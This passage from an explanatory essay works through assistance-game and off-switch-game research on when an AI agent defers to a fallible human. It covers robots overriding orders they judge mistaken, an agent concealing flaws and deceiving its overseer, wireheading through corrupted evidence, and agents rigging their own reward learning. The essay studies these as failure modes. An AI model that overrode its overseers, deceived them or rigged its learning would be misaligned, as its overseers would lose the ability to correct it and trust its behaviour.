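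| R's probability of clutter | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if H never errs | R waits if H errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

As R approaches certainty, the error rate it will tolerate falls to zero.

Sometimes R is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. In their view, a responsible car would not offer a child that young a prominent button for shutting it down. The car has a very good idea that it should drive safely to the school. Something might be wrong with its driving, but a toddler could hardly tell what, let alone respond sensibly. They add that the argument depends on the toddler's limited reasoning, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

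As an invented example, suppose driving on is worth 10 if the car is working properly, which has a probability of 0.999, and −1,000 if it has a dangerous fault. Weighted by probability, the benefit of driving on is 9.99 and the harm is 1, so the car should defer to a passenger only if she errs less than about 9% of the time (1/10.99). If an adult passenger makes one wrong decision in 100, Δ is about 0.9 and the car should leave her in control. If a toddler presses the button at random, Δ is about −4.5 and the car should ignore the press.

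The car has the same beliefs about its own driving in both cases. Only its estimate of the passenger differs, so a car that mistook an adult for a toddler would ignore her too.

### Overcautious and careless overseers

H may be much more likely to block a good action than to allow a bad one, or the reverse. She might refuse anything that looks unfamiliar, or approve requests without reading them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives her separate error rates for good and bad actions. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied H's mistakes, they assumed that R's belief about U follows a bell curve. The 2017 paper also drops that assumption.

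Wängberg and colleagues treat an H who makes mistakes as a perfectly rational player who sometimes has the opposite preferences. This works because H has only two options, so when she picks the worse one, she does what a rational person with the opposite preferences would do. Chance determines two things at the start: whether the action is good or bad for the real H, and whether the player R faces shares the real H's preferences or has them reversed. R and that player want the same outcome if she shares those preferences, but if hers are reversed, whatever one gains the other loses. R has to choose without knowing which situation it is in. Wängberg and colleagues therefore describe the game as non-cooperative, even though R is still trying to do what is best for the real H.

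Let e₊ be the probability that she stops a good action and e₋ the probability that she allows a bad one. The value of waiting is

P(U ≥ 0)·(1 − e₊)·E[U | U ≥ 0] + P(U < 0)·e₋·E[U | U < 0]

The printed theorem has the probability of stopping a bad action where it should have e₋, but the proof uses the right term. R needs only five numbers to choose between its three options: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the two error rates.

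In the box example, R should wait if 7e₊ + 6e₋ is less than 6. Setting the two rates equal gives 6/13 again, but the two kinds of mistake can affect R differently. Suppose H always recognises keepsakes but is often too cautious to part with clutter. Waiting is best as long as she wrongly stops R from throwing out less than 6/7 of the clutter, or about 86%. Now suppose instead that she never stops R from throwing out clutter but carelessly overlooks 90% of the keepsakes. Waiting is worth 7 − 0.3 × 0.9 × 20 = 1.6, which is still better than acting at once. Her refusals are rare but always justified, so R gains nothing by avoiding them.

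Wängberg and colleagues' result doesn't cover every pattern of irrationality, although they claim it does. Their formula multiplies an average error rate by an average value, which is correct only if H is equally likely to err about slightly good actions and extremely good ones, and likewise for bad actions. Suppose a good action is worth either 1 or 100, with equal probability, and H stops half of the actions worth 1 but none of those worth 100. Her error rate for good actions is 25% and their average value is 50.5, so the formula gives about 37.9 as the value of waiting, given a good action, when the true value is 50.25. The problem doesn't arise in the box example, which has only one good outcome and one bad one.

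### Mistakes that depend on what is at stake

A noisily rational H makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With the option of letting R go ahead worth U and the option of stopping it worth 0, the likelihood formula for her choices becomes

π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β))

In the box example, waiting remains best until β reaches about 95. By then, H stops R from throwing out clutter 47% of the time and lets it throw out keepsakes 45% of the time.

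Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out what happens if R's belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The derivation uses a property of normal distributions known as Stein's lemma:

E[U·π(U)] = μ·E[π(U)] + σ²·E[π′(U)]

Here π′(U) is the slope of π, or how quickly H becomes more willing to let R go ahead as the action gets better. The left-hand side is the value of waiting, so subtracting max{μ, 0} gives Δ.

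If μ is positive, R's best guess is to act. Subtracting μ leaves σ²·E[π′(U)] − μ·(1 − E[π(U)]), and 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that H stops R. If μ is negative, R's best guess is to switch itself off. There is nothing to subtract, and μ·E[π(U)] equals −|μ| times the probability that H tells R to go ahead. In both cases, H has overruled what R would have done by itself, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a correction. The two cases therefore combine into one formula:

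Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(correction)

The subtracted term is what R would expect to lose if corrections were just as frequent but independent of U, like shutdowns caused by lightning. The term σ²·E[π′] is what R gains because H's corrections depend on U. It grows with R's uncertainty and with how closely H's decisions follow the value of the action. If H were on average less willing to allow the action as U rose, this term would be negative and R should not wait at all.

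If μ = 1, σ = 2 and H is rational, her willingness jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0 and is flat everywhere else, so its average slope is the height of R's bell curve at zero, 0.176. Multiplying by σ² = 4 gives 0.704. A correction happens when U is negative, which has a probability of 0.309. Subtracting this probability times |μ| = 1 from 0.704 gives 0.396 when the intermediate values aren't rounded. Calculated directly, the value of waiting is 1.396 and the value of acting at once is 1, which matches the formula.

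Other values show how the two terms compete:

| μ | σ | H | Gain from informed corrections | Loss if corrections were random | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Rational | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 2 | Rational | 0.704 | 0.309 | 0.396 |
| 3 | 2 | Rational | 0.259 | 0.200 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 2 | Noisy, β = 10 | 0.099 | 0.475 | −0.376 |
| 1 | 6 | Noisy, β = 10 | 0.829 | 0.477 | 0.352 |

If H is rational, Δ is always positive, but it shrinks towards zero as σ does, so R has less reason to wait as it learns more about H. Δ also shrinks as μ moves away from zero in either direction, because R's best guess is then less likely to be wrong.

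When β is 10 and σ is 2, most of the values that R considers possible are too small for H to judge well, and R does better without her. If σ is 6, R does better by waiting for the same H's decision. She still overrules R nearly half the time, but she decides better when the stakes are high, and R now considers high stakes likely.

For a noisily rational H, the average slope equals E[π(1 − π)]/β. The product π(1 − π) is largest when she is equally likely to stop R or let it go ahead, and close to zero when her decision is almost certain. R therefore has little to gain from an H who almost always presses the switch. A larger β means her decisions follow U more loosely, and a very large β makes them nearly useless to R.

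If μ is zero, the subtracted term is also zero, so waiting is best for every finite β. R then has no preference between acting and switching itself off, so even a very unreliable H can only help.

### How uncertain to make the agent

Since Δ grows with σ, a designer might want to make R as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this approach by simulating a designer who builds R for customers she has not met. She knows how U varies among them, perhaps from market research, and R receives a noisy signal of what its customer wants. She can make R more uncertain by programming it to treat the signal as noisier than it is.

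The more uncertain R was, the stronger its incentive to wait. But R produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted, and less when the designer added more uncertainty.

The earlier example of a binding answer showed that an overconfident R acts alone when H would be better off if it asked permission. An underconfident R makes the opposite mistake. Suppose H errs 10% of the time and the evidence supports a 0.99 probability of clutter. A well-calibrated R is right to act at once and earns 9.7. If the designer has held R's probability down to 0.7, R waits for H. It then earns only 8.9, because H's mistakes do more harm in this case than her corrections do good.

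Excessive uncertainty loses even more value when R has many possible actions. In the simulations, the designer had to sacrifice more value to give R the same incentive to wait when it had more actions to choose from. Suppose R could do any of ten jobs around the house, and H has hinted that she would like the kitchen cleaned. If R gives her hint almost no weight, it may propose to reorganise the bookshelves. She can refuse and prevent any harm, but refusing doesn't give R a better proposal, so the kitchen stays dirty.

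Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one ineffective, so designers should represent R's uncertainty accurately. Hadfield-Menell told Filan in 2021 that methods for tracking uncertainty about goals were not good enough for systems capable of posing an existential threat, so he did not think building a system of that time as the solution to an assistance game would meaningfully reduce the risk. He saw assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis that could point researchers to problems worth solving, such as how to estimate uncertainty about what people want.

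## When the human's answer and her behaviour disagree

R can learn what H wants by watching her and by asking her, but her behaviour and her answers do not always agree. Suppose R has a box of papers and has seen H keep a similar one. R asks what to do with the box, and she says, "Throw it out." R now has two conflicting pieces of evidence about the same θ.

### What the standard model does with a conflict

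Jeon and colleagues model H's answer and her action as noisily rational choices based on the same θ, each with its own error rate. R multiplies their likelihoods.

The calculation is simplest with odds, meaning the probability of clutter divided by the probability of keepsakes. R starts with odds of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. With β = 7.2, H is four times as likely to keep a similar box if the papers are keepsakes, so seeing her keep one divides the odds by 4. If a fraction r of her answers are right, her answer multiplies the odds by r/(1 − r):

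odds of clutter = 7/3 × 1/4 × r/(1 − r)

R should throw the box out if the odds are above 2, which corresponds to a probability above 2/3.

If H's answers are right 90% of the time, the probability of clutter is 0.84 and throwing the box out is worth 0.84 × 10 − 0.16 × 20 = 5.2. If they are right 70% of the time, the probability is 0.58 and throwing it out is worth −2.7, so R should leave the box alone. The break-even accuracy is about 77%. H has said and done the same things in both cases, so R's decision depends only on how reliable it assumes her answers are.

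It depends just as much on how reliable R assumes her behaviour is:

| β for H's behaviour | Probability of clutter after she keeps a similar box | R follows her answer if her answers are right more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 99% of the time |
| 7.2 | 0.37 | 77% |
| 20 | 0.59 | 59% |
| 100 | 0.68 | 49% |

R's designers have to assume or measure how often a real person slips or misspeaks, because the definition of an assistance game includes a prior over θ but not these error rates.

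Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated how reliable simulated people's feedback was by giving them a known reward function and checking how well their feedback matched it. They made separate estimates for demonstrations, comparisons and stopping the robot, then used these estimates to interpret feedback about an unknown reward function. When the simulated people made many errors, this worked much better than assuming a default error rate and about as well as knowing the true one. Overestimating people's reliability did more harm than underestimating it.

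That last finding comes from learning with one kind of feedback at a time, and it helps less when H's answer and behaviour disagree. If R gives one source less weight, it favours the other. Suppose R cautiously assumes β = 20 for H's behaviour instead of 7.2. An answer that is right only 70% of the time is then enough to make R throw the box out, at an expected value of 3.0. Measuring errors on an assigned task also has a limit. If H sorted a stranger's papers by fixed rules, R could count her mistakes, but it would not learn how hard she finds it to part with her own papers.

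### Possible explanations for the conflict

In the standard model, each disagreement is an accident. H made a mistake either when she kept the similar box or when she answered. Other explanations support different conclusions. In the table, her answers are right 90% of the time unless the explanation implies otherwise.

| Explanation | Probability of clutter | Expected reward for throwing out the box | What R should do |
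|---|---|---|---|
| An accidental slip | 0.84 | 5.2 | Throw it out |
| H keeps every box, against her own better judgement | 0.95 | 8.6 | Follow her answer |
| H misunderstood the question | 0.37 | −8.9 | Leave the box and ask in another way |
| H has changed her mind since she kept the other box | 0.95 | 8.6 | Go by the newer evidence |
| The bin was full, which R did not know | 0.95 | 8.6 | Ignore what she did with the other box |
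| H is sometimes wrong about what the papers are | 0.87 | 6.2 | Look in the box, or show her what is in it |

Weakness of will makes behaviour a poor guide to what H wants. If she wants to clear out her papers but can never bring herself to do it, she would have kept the other box whatever it held, so R learns nothing from her keeping it. If she then tells R to throw this box out, doing so is worth 5.3 even if her answers are right only 70% of the time. But H may also answer on impulse, saying "Throw it out" in irritation and regretting it by evening. If R cannot tell whether her answer or her behaviour was the impulse, it can put the box in the garage for a week, which does little harm and keeps both options open.

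If H misunderstood the question, her answer is worthless. She may have thought R meant the empty carton next to the papers. If her answers are otherwise right 90% of the time, a 31% chance that she misunderstood is enough to make leaving the box the better choice. Repeating the question would probably produce the same misunderstanding. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, describe a person who asks a robot for tea. She wants good tea leaves but doesn't mention them, because it hasn't occurred to her that the robot might use the stale ones at the bottom of the cupboard. They argue that asking whether she is sure that tea is all she needs would fail, because her beliefs about the task made her request incomplete. R would do better to describe the result: "I'm going to throw out the letters in this box. Is that right?"

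Old evidence about H's preference is weaker if she may have changed her mind. In an assistance game her preference θ stays fixed, so a box she kept last year counts as much as one she kept this morning. Suppose R instead allows a 50% chance that her preference has been drawn afresh from the prior since last year. Given an answer today that is right 70% of the time, this raises the value of throwing the box out from −2.7 to 1.8. If she had given the answer last year and kept the similar box today, the same reasoning would favour her behaviour over her answer.

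As with the full bin, R may misread H's behaviour because it is wrong about her options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because she cannot see the cheaper, larger one. A robot that thinks she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging and fewer peanuts. If she later asks the robot for the cheap packet, her words will seem to contradict her behaviour, though her preferences were consistent.

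Errors shared by both sources are harder to notice. H might have forgotten what is in the boxes and think that old letters are old bills. Her answer and her behaviour would then both follow the same false belief. Suppose this happens 5% of the time, and overall her answers are still right 90% of the time and her actions 80%. If both point to clutter, they should multiply R's odds by about 16, instead of the 36 that would apply if her errors were independent. Because a shared error makes the sources agree, settling a conflict between them will not remove it. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) cites an experiment in which people thought they wanted an autonomous car to drive as they do but actually preferred a more defensive one. Their opinions and their own driving would both have misled the car in the same way.

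### Why Bayes' rule alone does not find the cause

The standard agent cannot tell these explanations apart because θ is the only thing it is uncertain about. It can calculate that the papers are clutter with probability 0.84, but it has no variable for why H kept the other box. Its designers would have to add one, z, and say how H behaves and answers under each cause:

P(θ, z | behaviour, answer) ∝ P(θ) · P(z) · P(behaviour | θ, z) · P(answer | θ, z)

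R may still be unable to tell why H kept the similar box. Whether she keeps every box or the bin was full, she was certain to keep that one, and she says "Throw it out" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Both explanations predict the evidence equally well, so R's relative belief in them stays where its designers set it. To separate them, R needs a case in which they make different predictions, such as what H does with clutter when the bin is empty. As with biases in general, though, nothing H does could separate some combinations of preferences and causes.

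R can also ask H why she kept the other box. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, a simulated car shows the user two ways of driving, then asks which she prefers and which feature made the difference. The algorithm assigns a separate error rate to each answer. It learned users' preferences faster with both questions than with the comparison alone, and people in a pilot study chose more accurately when they also had to name a feature. But the reason H gives can also be wrong. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, cite classic psychology research which found that people often explain their choices by what they think should have mattered.

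### Obeying orders or acting on inferred preferences

H's latest order may also conflict with what R has learned from her earlier ones. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a game in which H gives R an order at every step and R decides whether to carry it out. H knows θ and is noisily rational. One kind of robot always obeys, while the other estimates θ from all her orders so far and takes the best action under that estimate.

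Milli and colleagues measure how often R obeys and its autonomy advantage, which is the extra reward H gets compared with an R that always obeys. With a correct model, the best R acts on the average of its belief about θ, and its expected advantage is never negative. It obeys every order only if H is perfectly rational. If one in five of her orders is a mistake, an R that has learned her preferences follows the correct orders and overrides the mistaken ones. The more mistakes she makes, the more reward R can eventually add by overriding her, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

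Averaging over all possible values of θ often takes too much computation, so Milli and colleagues also study a simpler robot that ignores the prior and picks the θ under which H's orders are most likely. This robot follows her first order whenever some θ would make that order the best one, and no other robot that acts on an estimate of θ is more obedient on the first order. It also behaves the same whatever error rate it assumes for her, because a wrong rate only scales its estimate of θ, which doesn't change which action looks best.

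That second property does not carry over to the box example. It holds when one error rate applies to all the evidence, but here R has an answer and an action, and needs to know how reliable each is relative to the other. When H's answers are right 90% of the time, the evidence favours clutter (its likelihood is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, against 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for keepsakes). When they are right 70% of the time, it favours keepsakes (0.24 against 0.14).

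Results are much worse if R's model leaves out something H cares about. Suppose she asks R to frame one of three photographs, and R's model includes only size and sharpness. One photograph is small and blurred, one is medium in both, and one is large and sharp. She chooses the medium one because her daughter is in it. Whatever weights R gives to size and sharpness, one of the other two scores at least as well, so R treats her order as a mistake however often she repeats it.

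In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and H was sometimes worse off than with a blindly obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary, but they still did better than the blindly obedient robot and eventually learned to ignore those features. Designers should therefore give R too many features rather than too few.

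A proposed test lets R check whether its model is missing features. R obeys all of its first ten orders, then works out for each one whether it would have chosen to obey if it had received no other orders. A robot of the simpler kind with the right features should find that it would have obeyed nearly all of them. If R would have obeyed well below 100%, it concludes that its model is incomplete and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did no harm to the others.

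These games had randomly generated features, a noisily rational H and no lasting consequences from one step to the next. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience. In the box example, obeying means throwing the papers out, the one option R cannot reverse. Obedience is a safer default when H orders R to stop than when she orders it to destroy something.

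### Merging two conflicting reward functions

Another approach is to assume that at least one source is wrong, without deciding which. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may be trying to eat healthily and giving in to temptation. Learning her preferences from what she says would lead to a confident but wrong conclusion in the first case, and learning them from what she eats would do so in the second.

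Bayes' rule can produce nonsense here, because every hypothesis makes one of the sources very unlikely. Suppose R also considers that Alice might want pasta. These invented likelihoods show what can happen:

| What Alice wants | Likelihood of her words | Likelihood of her behaviour | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.00099 | 22% |
| Cake | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.00099 | 22% |
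| Pasta | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 56% |

R concludes that she probably wants pasta, which neither source suggests.

Averaging the two reward functions has a similar fault. In another example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Alice asks for the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. The options are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. Her words suggest that an hour matters nine times as much as a dollar, and her past purchases suggest the reverse. If R averages the weights, an hour matters as much as a dollar, and R books the 5-hour flight without asking her. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want R to stay uncertain enough that any of the four flights could be right, and to ask Alice before booking.

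They list four properties that a merged belief should have. It should allow for each source being right about some features and wrong about others. It should include compromises between the two sources. If both sources imply the same behaviour, the merged belief should imply it too. Finally, one source should not outweigh the other just because its numbers are larger.

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) builds on *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats a written reward function as evidence of what its writer wants, to be read in light of the situations she had in mind. To combine two reward functions, MIRD picks a random proportion, say 30%, and simulates a set of behaviour in which 30% comes from an agent maximising the first function and 70% from an agent maximising the second. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward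 function that would explain the whole set. Repeating this with other proportions gives a range of reward functions that lead to behaviour between those of the original two.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that if R acts on any reward function in this range, H does at least as well as she would under the worse of the two original reward functions. No merging method can guarantee more, but the guarantee helps little if both sources are badly wrong. A variant, MIRD-IF, also mixes in behaviour from every combination of the two sources' feature weights, so it allows for more ways the sources could be wrong but gives R less guidance.

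MIRD and MIRD-IF were compared in a small simulated kitchen, where R can turn flour into dough for cake or toast, or use it directly for pasta. One source strongly favours cake, the other strongly favours toast, and both slightly favour pasta. With MIRD, R makes dough, which it can use for either cake or toast. With MIRD-IF, R leaves the flour alone in case both sources are wrong and H wants pasta. Which choice is better depends on how far R should trust the points on which its sources agree. The method has only been shown to work in this toy world, and each sample requires solving a full inference problem.

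In the box example, giving each source equal weight would put the probability of clutter at 0.5. Throwing the box out would then be worth −5, so R would leave it, and a reliable answer would be worth 5. Merging the sources leaves R uncertain about what H wants, which gives R a reason to avoid irreversible actions and find out more.

### Whether words or choices deserve priority

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they want, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices imply they want. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) says that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions and what is socially acceptable, while revealed preferences reflect choices made under constraints.

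Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, make a strong case against relying on choices to infer what people want. A party guest who empties a bowl of crisps may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. In their model, an impulsive self reacts to whatever is in front of it, and a forward-looking self decides only when the impulsive self is not interested. They apply the model to online platforms that judge what users want by how long they stay.

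Suppose H enjoys an average of five videos per visit, each worth 1 more to her than whatever else she could be doing, and each further video leaves her 1 worse off. If she then continues to another video on impulse half the time, she watches six on average and gains 4. If she does so 80% of the time, she watches nine and gains only 1. At 90%, a visit would leave her 4 worse off, so she stays away. A platform that measures only viewing time records steady improvement until she quits, even if its aim is to make her happy.

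The argument shows that behaviour can mislead, but not that what people say is accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the forward-looking self has the person's actual preferences. Many people would agree, but this assumption is normative, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that R cannot learn such assumptions from behaviour.

The best argument for learning from a person's choices instead of her statements is that people are bad at describing what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, a person's choices and another copy her instructions, and had both predict her choices in 13 new pairs. The copy with her choices was right 74% of the time, the copy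 with her instructions 71%, and the model with no information about her 65%. Two well-chosen examples of her choices were as useful as her instructions.

Written instructions could have conveyed people's preferences. When Claude wrote the instructions based on a person's choices, predictions from those instructions were right 73% of the time. People also didn't know which agent suited them. Among those for whom one agent did better, only 56% picked it, which is not significantly better than chance.

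Ellis and Huang scored both agents by what people chose later, so their test assumes that choices show what people want. That assumption is reasonable for lotteries, where little tempts anyone to act against her own judgement. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when she gives too much weight to the present or wants to make a good impression.

Some apparent conflicts come from comparing a vague statement with a specific choice. Chen and colleagues analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much they valued qualities such as factuality and creativity in AI responses, and then rated responses from 21 language models. People who gave a quality high priority tended to prefer models that others saw as strong on it, but they did not prefer responses that scored higher on measurable features used as proxies for it. Specific requests were more informative.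 People who had asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length in their ratings, even in other conversations. So before R decides that H's words and actions conflict, it should check whether it has interpreted her words correctly.

The human's choices are a better guide to her preferences than her answers when she has chosen often, with a clear view of her options and little temptation. Her answers are the better guide when she has a known habit that she regrets, when her circumstances have changed, or when she is asking for something specific that she has never had the chance to choose.

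### What current assistants do

There is no accepted rule for resolving conflicts between a human's answer and her behaviour. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) raises the questions of which preferences should dominate and how systems should treat habits that users might not endorse on reflection, but does not answer them.

Language models resolve these conflicts differently. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the choices and the instructions led to different predictions about a quarter of the time. When given both, Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of these cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang suggest that differences in training may explain the gap, but they did not test this.

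Designers of personal assistants have tried several rules. The agent in *From Profiling to Synthesis* (2026) gives more weight to explicit feedback than to patterns in behaviour, on the grounds that behaviour is noisier. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) tests a prompt that tells a model to decide, for each past conversation, whether to apply or suppress the preferences that conversation implies. The model should suppress preferences that conflict with the user's actual intent, but it has to infer that intent itself.

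Relying more on past behaviour can make an assistant worse at following requests. In *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026), a language model chose between software tools using statistics about which ones the user preferred. A stricter instruction to follow the statistics reduced its accuracy from 96.4% to 89.2% when users asked for a particular tool.

The kitchen assistant in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026) uses the user's earlier requests only to resolve ambiguity in what she says. She asks it to put "that fruit" on the table. An orange is already there, which leaves an apple and a banana, and the agent picks the banana because it fits her earlier requests better. This works well for ambiguous orders. But "Throw it out" is unambiguous once R knows which box H means, so under this rule her answer would always override the evidence from the box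 she kept.

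## When preferences change, can be influenced, or belong to several people

The basic assistance game has one human, whose θ never changes, whatever R does. R also sees her actions correctly and knows how they depend on θ. Real people can be fooled and persuaded, they change their minds, and they often share a machine with others who want something different.

### The house with hidden flaws

Suppose R builds houses for H. It can build openly, so that she sees any flaws, or it can conceal them. Four out of five of its houses have no flaws. H looks at each house and either approves it or has it torn down. An openly built house is worth 10 to her if she approves it, and a house she has torn down is worth 0. She tears down any house with visible flaws, so building openly is worth an average of 0.8 × 10 = 8 per house.

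R doesn't know how H feels about concealment. Under θ₀ she hates it, and approving a house built that way is worth −100. Under θ₁ she enjoys it, and approving is worth 11. R gives each a probability of 0.5.

In an optimal policy pair, H responds to concealment in the way that is best given her θ. R therefore expects her to tear the house down under θ₀ and approve it under θ₁, so a concealed house is worth 0.5 × 11 = 5.5. This is 2.5 less than a house built openly, but R would learn from her response which θ is true. If θ₁ is true, each later house will be worth 3 more, so the expected gain is 1.5 per later house. If at least two more houses remain to be built after this one, R conceals the flaws to find out what she likes.

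A real buyer can't object to something she can't see, so she approves the house. R concludes that she enjoys being deceived and builds the rest the same way. If she hates deception, she loses 100 on each house, while R believes she gains 11.

The mistake is in R's model of H. If R knew that H never notices concealment, it would learn nothing from her approval. A concealed house would then be worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 100 = −44.5, and R would build openly. A slightly more realistic model isn't enough, though. If R assumes she overlooks concealment 5% of the time, one approval still raises the probability of θ₁ to 95%, and R goes on concealing flaws.

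R can also influence what it learns by choosing which options to show H. Suppose H prefers A to B, B to C and C to A when she sees two options at a time, and picks C most often when she sees all three. R thinks A is worthless and is unsure whether B or C is best. Showing all three carries a slightly larger penalty, so R shows her only B and C. She picks B, and R becomes confident that B is best, although she would probably have picked C from all three. No fixed ranking fits all her choices, but R never sees the choices that would reveal this.

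### Wireheading

Wireheading means tampering with the source of the evidence about reward, so that an agent's readings are high while the real results are poor. An ordinary reinforcement learner receives its reward through some channel, and a capable one could gain by taking control of that channel. In an assistance game, R's reward depends on θ and R never observes that reward, so a false reading is worth nothing to R. The game still doesn't rule out wireheading, because R has to learn θ from observations, which can also be corrupted.

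Suppose R can work in the kitchen or in the study. A fault in the study's camera swaps two of H's gestures, so that when she tells R to leave, R sees the gesture for "stay". R assumes that what it sees is correct and that H makes the right gesture 80% of the time. Each time she tells R to leave, R therefore multiplies by 4 the odds that she wants it in the study. If the odds start out even, they are 64 to 1 after three gestures. The more often she tries to send R away, the more certain it becomes that it should stay. Nothing she does while R is in the kitchen shows which room she prefers, so R has no evidence against this conclusion.

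R might have entered the study by chance and was not looking for a faulty camera, but once there it has no reason to leave. The same thing could happen with a perfect camera if something in the room changed H's behaviour, as a drug or propaganda might.

If R allows a 10% chance that the camera swaps gestures, its confidence that she wants it in the study can never rise above 90%, because a swapped "leave" looks exactly like a real "stay". R needs evidence from another source to settle the matter. Even that won't help if the other sources have the same fault, for example because every room R might check has the same kind of camera.

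### Learning that the agent can rig

In these examples, R is mistaken about the evidence, but R can also have a motive to steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that act on their reward function while still learning it. In the main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The child can earn a reward of 10 if the answer is banker, but only 1 if it is doctor.

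| What the child knows | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | It may change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | It decides the answer | Riggable |

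A learning process assigns a probability to each reward function, given everything R has done and seen. It is unriggable if the average reward function that R expects to end up with is the same whatever policy R follows. It is uninfluenceable if the environment μ determines how likely each reward function is, and R's history serves only as evidence about μ:

P(reward function | history) = Σ_μ P(reward function | μ) · P(μ | history)

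Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. In the second row of the table, no fact determines which career is right when the parents disagree, so the child's choice of parent settles it.

An agent that can rig its learning process may accept a sure loss to do so. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whichever career turns out to be right. In the riggable case, the child still asks her and gets 10 − 1 = 9, because asking the father would bring only 1. Yet asking her is worse than asking him by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a loss of this kind, while every riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

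An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether R plays White or Black at chess, and R is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, R can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. "White wins" and "Black wins" each still have a probability of one half of being R's reward function, so the process is unriggable. But R makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

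Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a grid with a pile of money, a stethoscope and the two parents. Each step cost 0.1, and the mother's answer counted as the correct one. They compared an agent that could influence its own learning with one whose learning they had made uninfluenceable:

| What the parents say | What the first agent does | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Second agent's reward |
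|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, though it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the agent knows that either parent would say "doctor". It avoids asking because, until it hears the answer, it counts the money at half its value.

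The second agent's goal depends on what would have happened under a fixed policy, here going straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope as an example. If R's goal is whatever reward function the envelope contains in an hour, R can write its own. If the goal is whatever the envelope would have contained had nobody switched R on, changing the contents achieves nothing. For this fix to work, the designers must precisely define terms like "asking" and "mother" beforehand. A process that people can modify while R is running will almost certainly be riggable, which is a problem for anyone who wants to correct R during that time.

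### Why a fixed θ removes the motive

The Bayesian reply is that an assistance game doesn't have this problem, because H's preferences were settled before R did anything. Her answers are only evidence about those preferences, so R cannot change the preferences by changing her answers.

In the box example, suppose R can ask H a neutral question about the papers, which she always answers correctly, or a leading one ("This is just old junk, isn't it?"), to which she always says yes. What R prefers depends on how it treats her answer:

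| How R treats the answer | Expected reward from the neutral question | Expected reward from the leading question |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence about a fixed θ, knowing that she always says yes to the leading question | 7 | 1 |
| As evidence about a fixed θ, wrongly assuming that both questions get correct answers | 7 | 7 |
| As correct once it hears it, though it predicts that she will say yes | 7 | 10 |
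| As the definition of what is good for her | 7 | 10 |

In every row, the leading question is really worth only 1 to H on average, because R learns nothing from it and throws the papers out.

In the first row, R knows that the leading question is useless and asks the neutral one. In the second, R doesn't realise that the question affects her answer. It might ask the leading question and be misled, but it sees no advantage in doing so. Both follow from a property of Bayes' rule. For any question q,

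Σ_y P(y | q) · P(θ | y, q) = P(θ)

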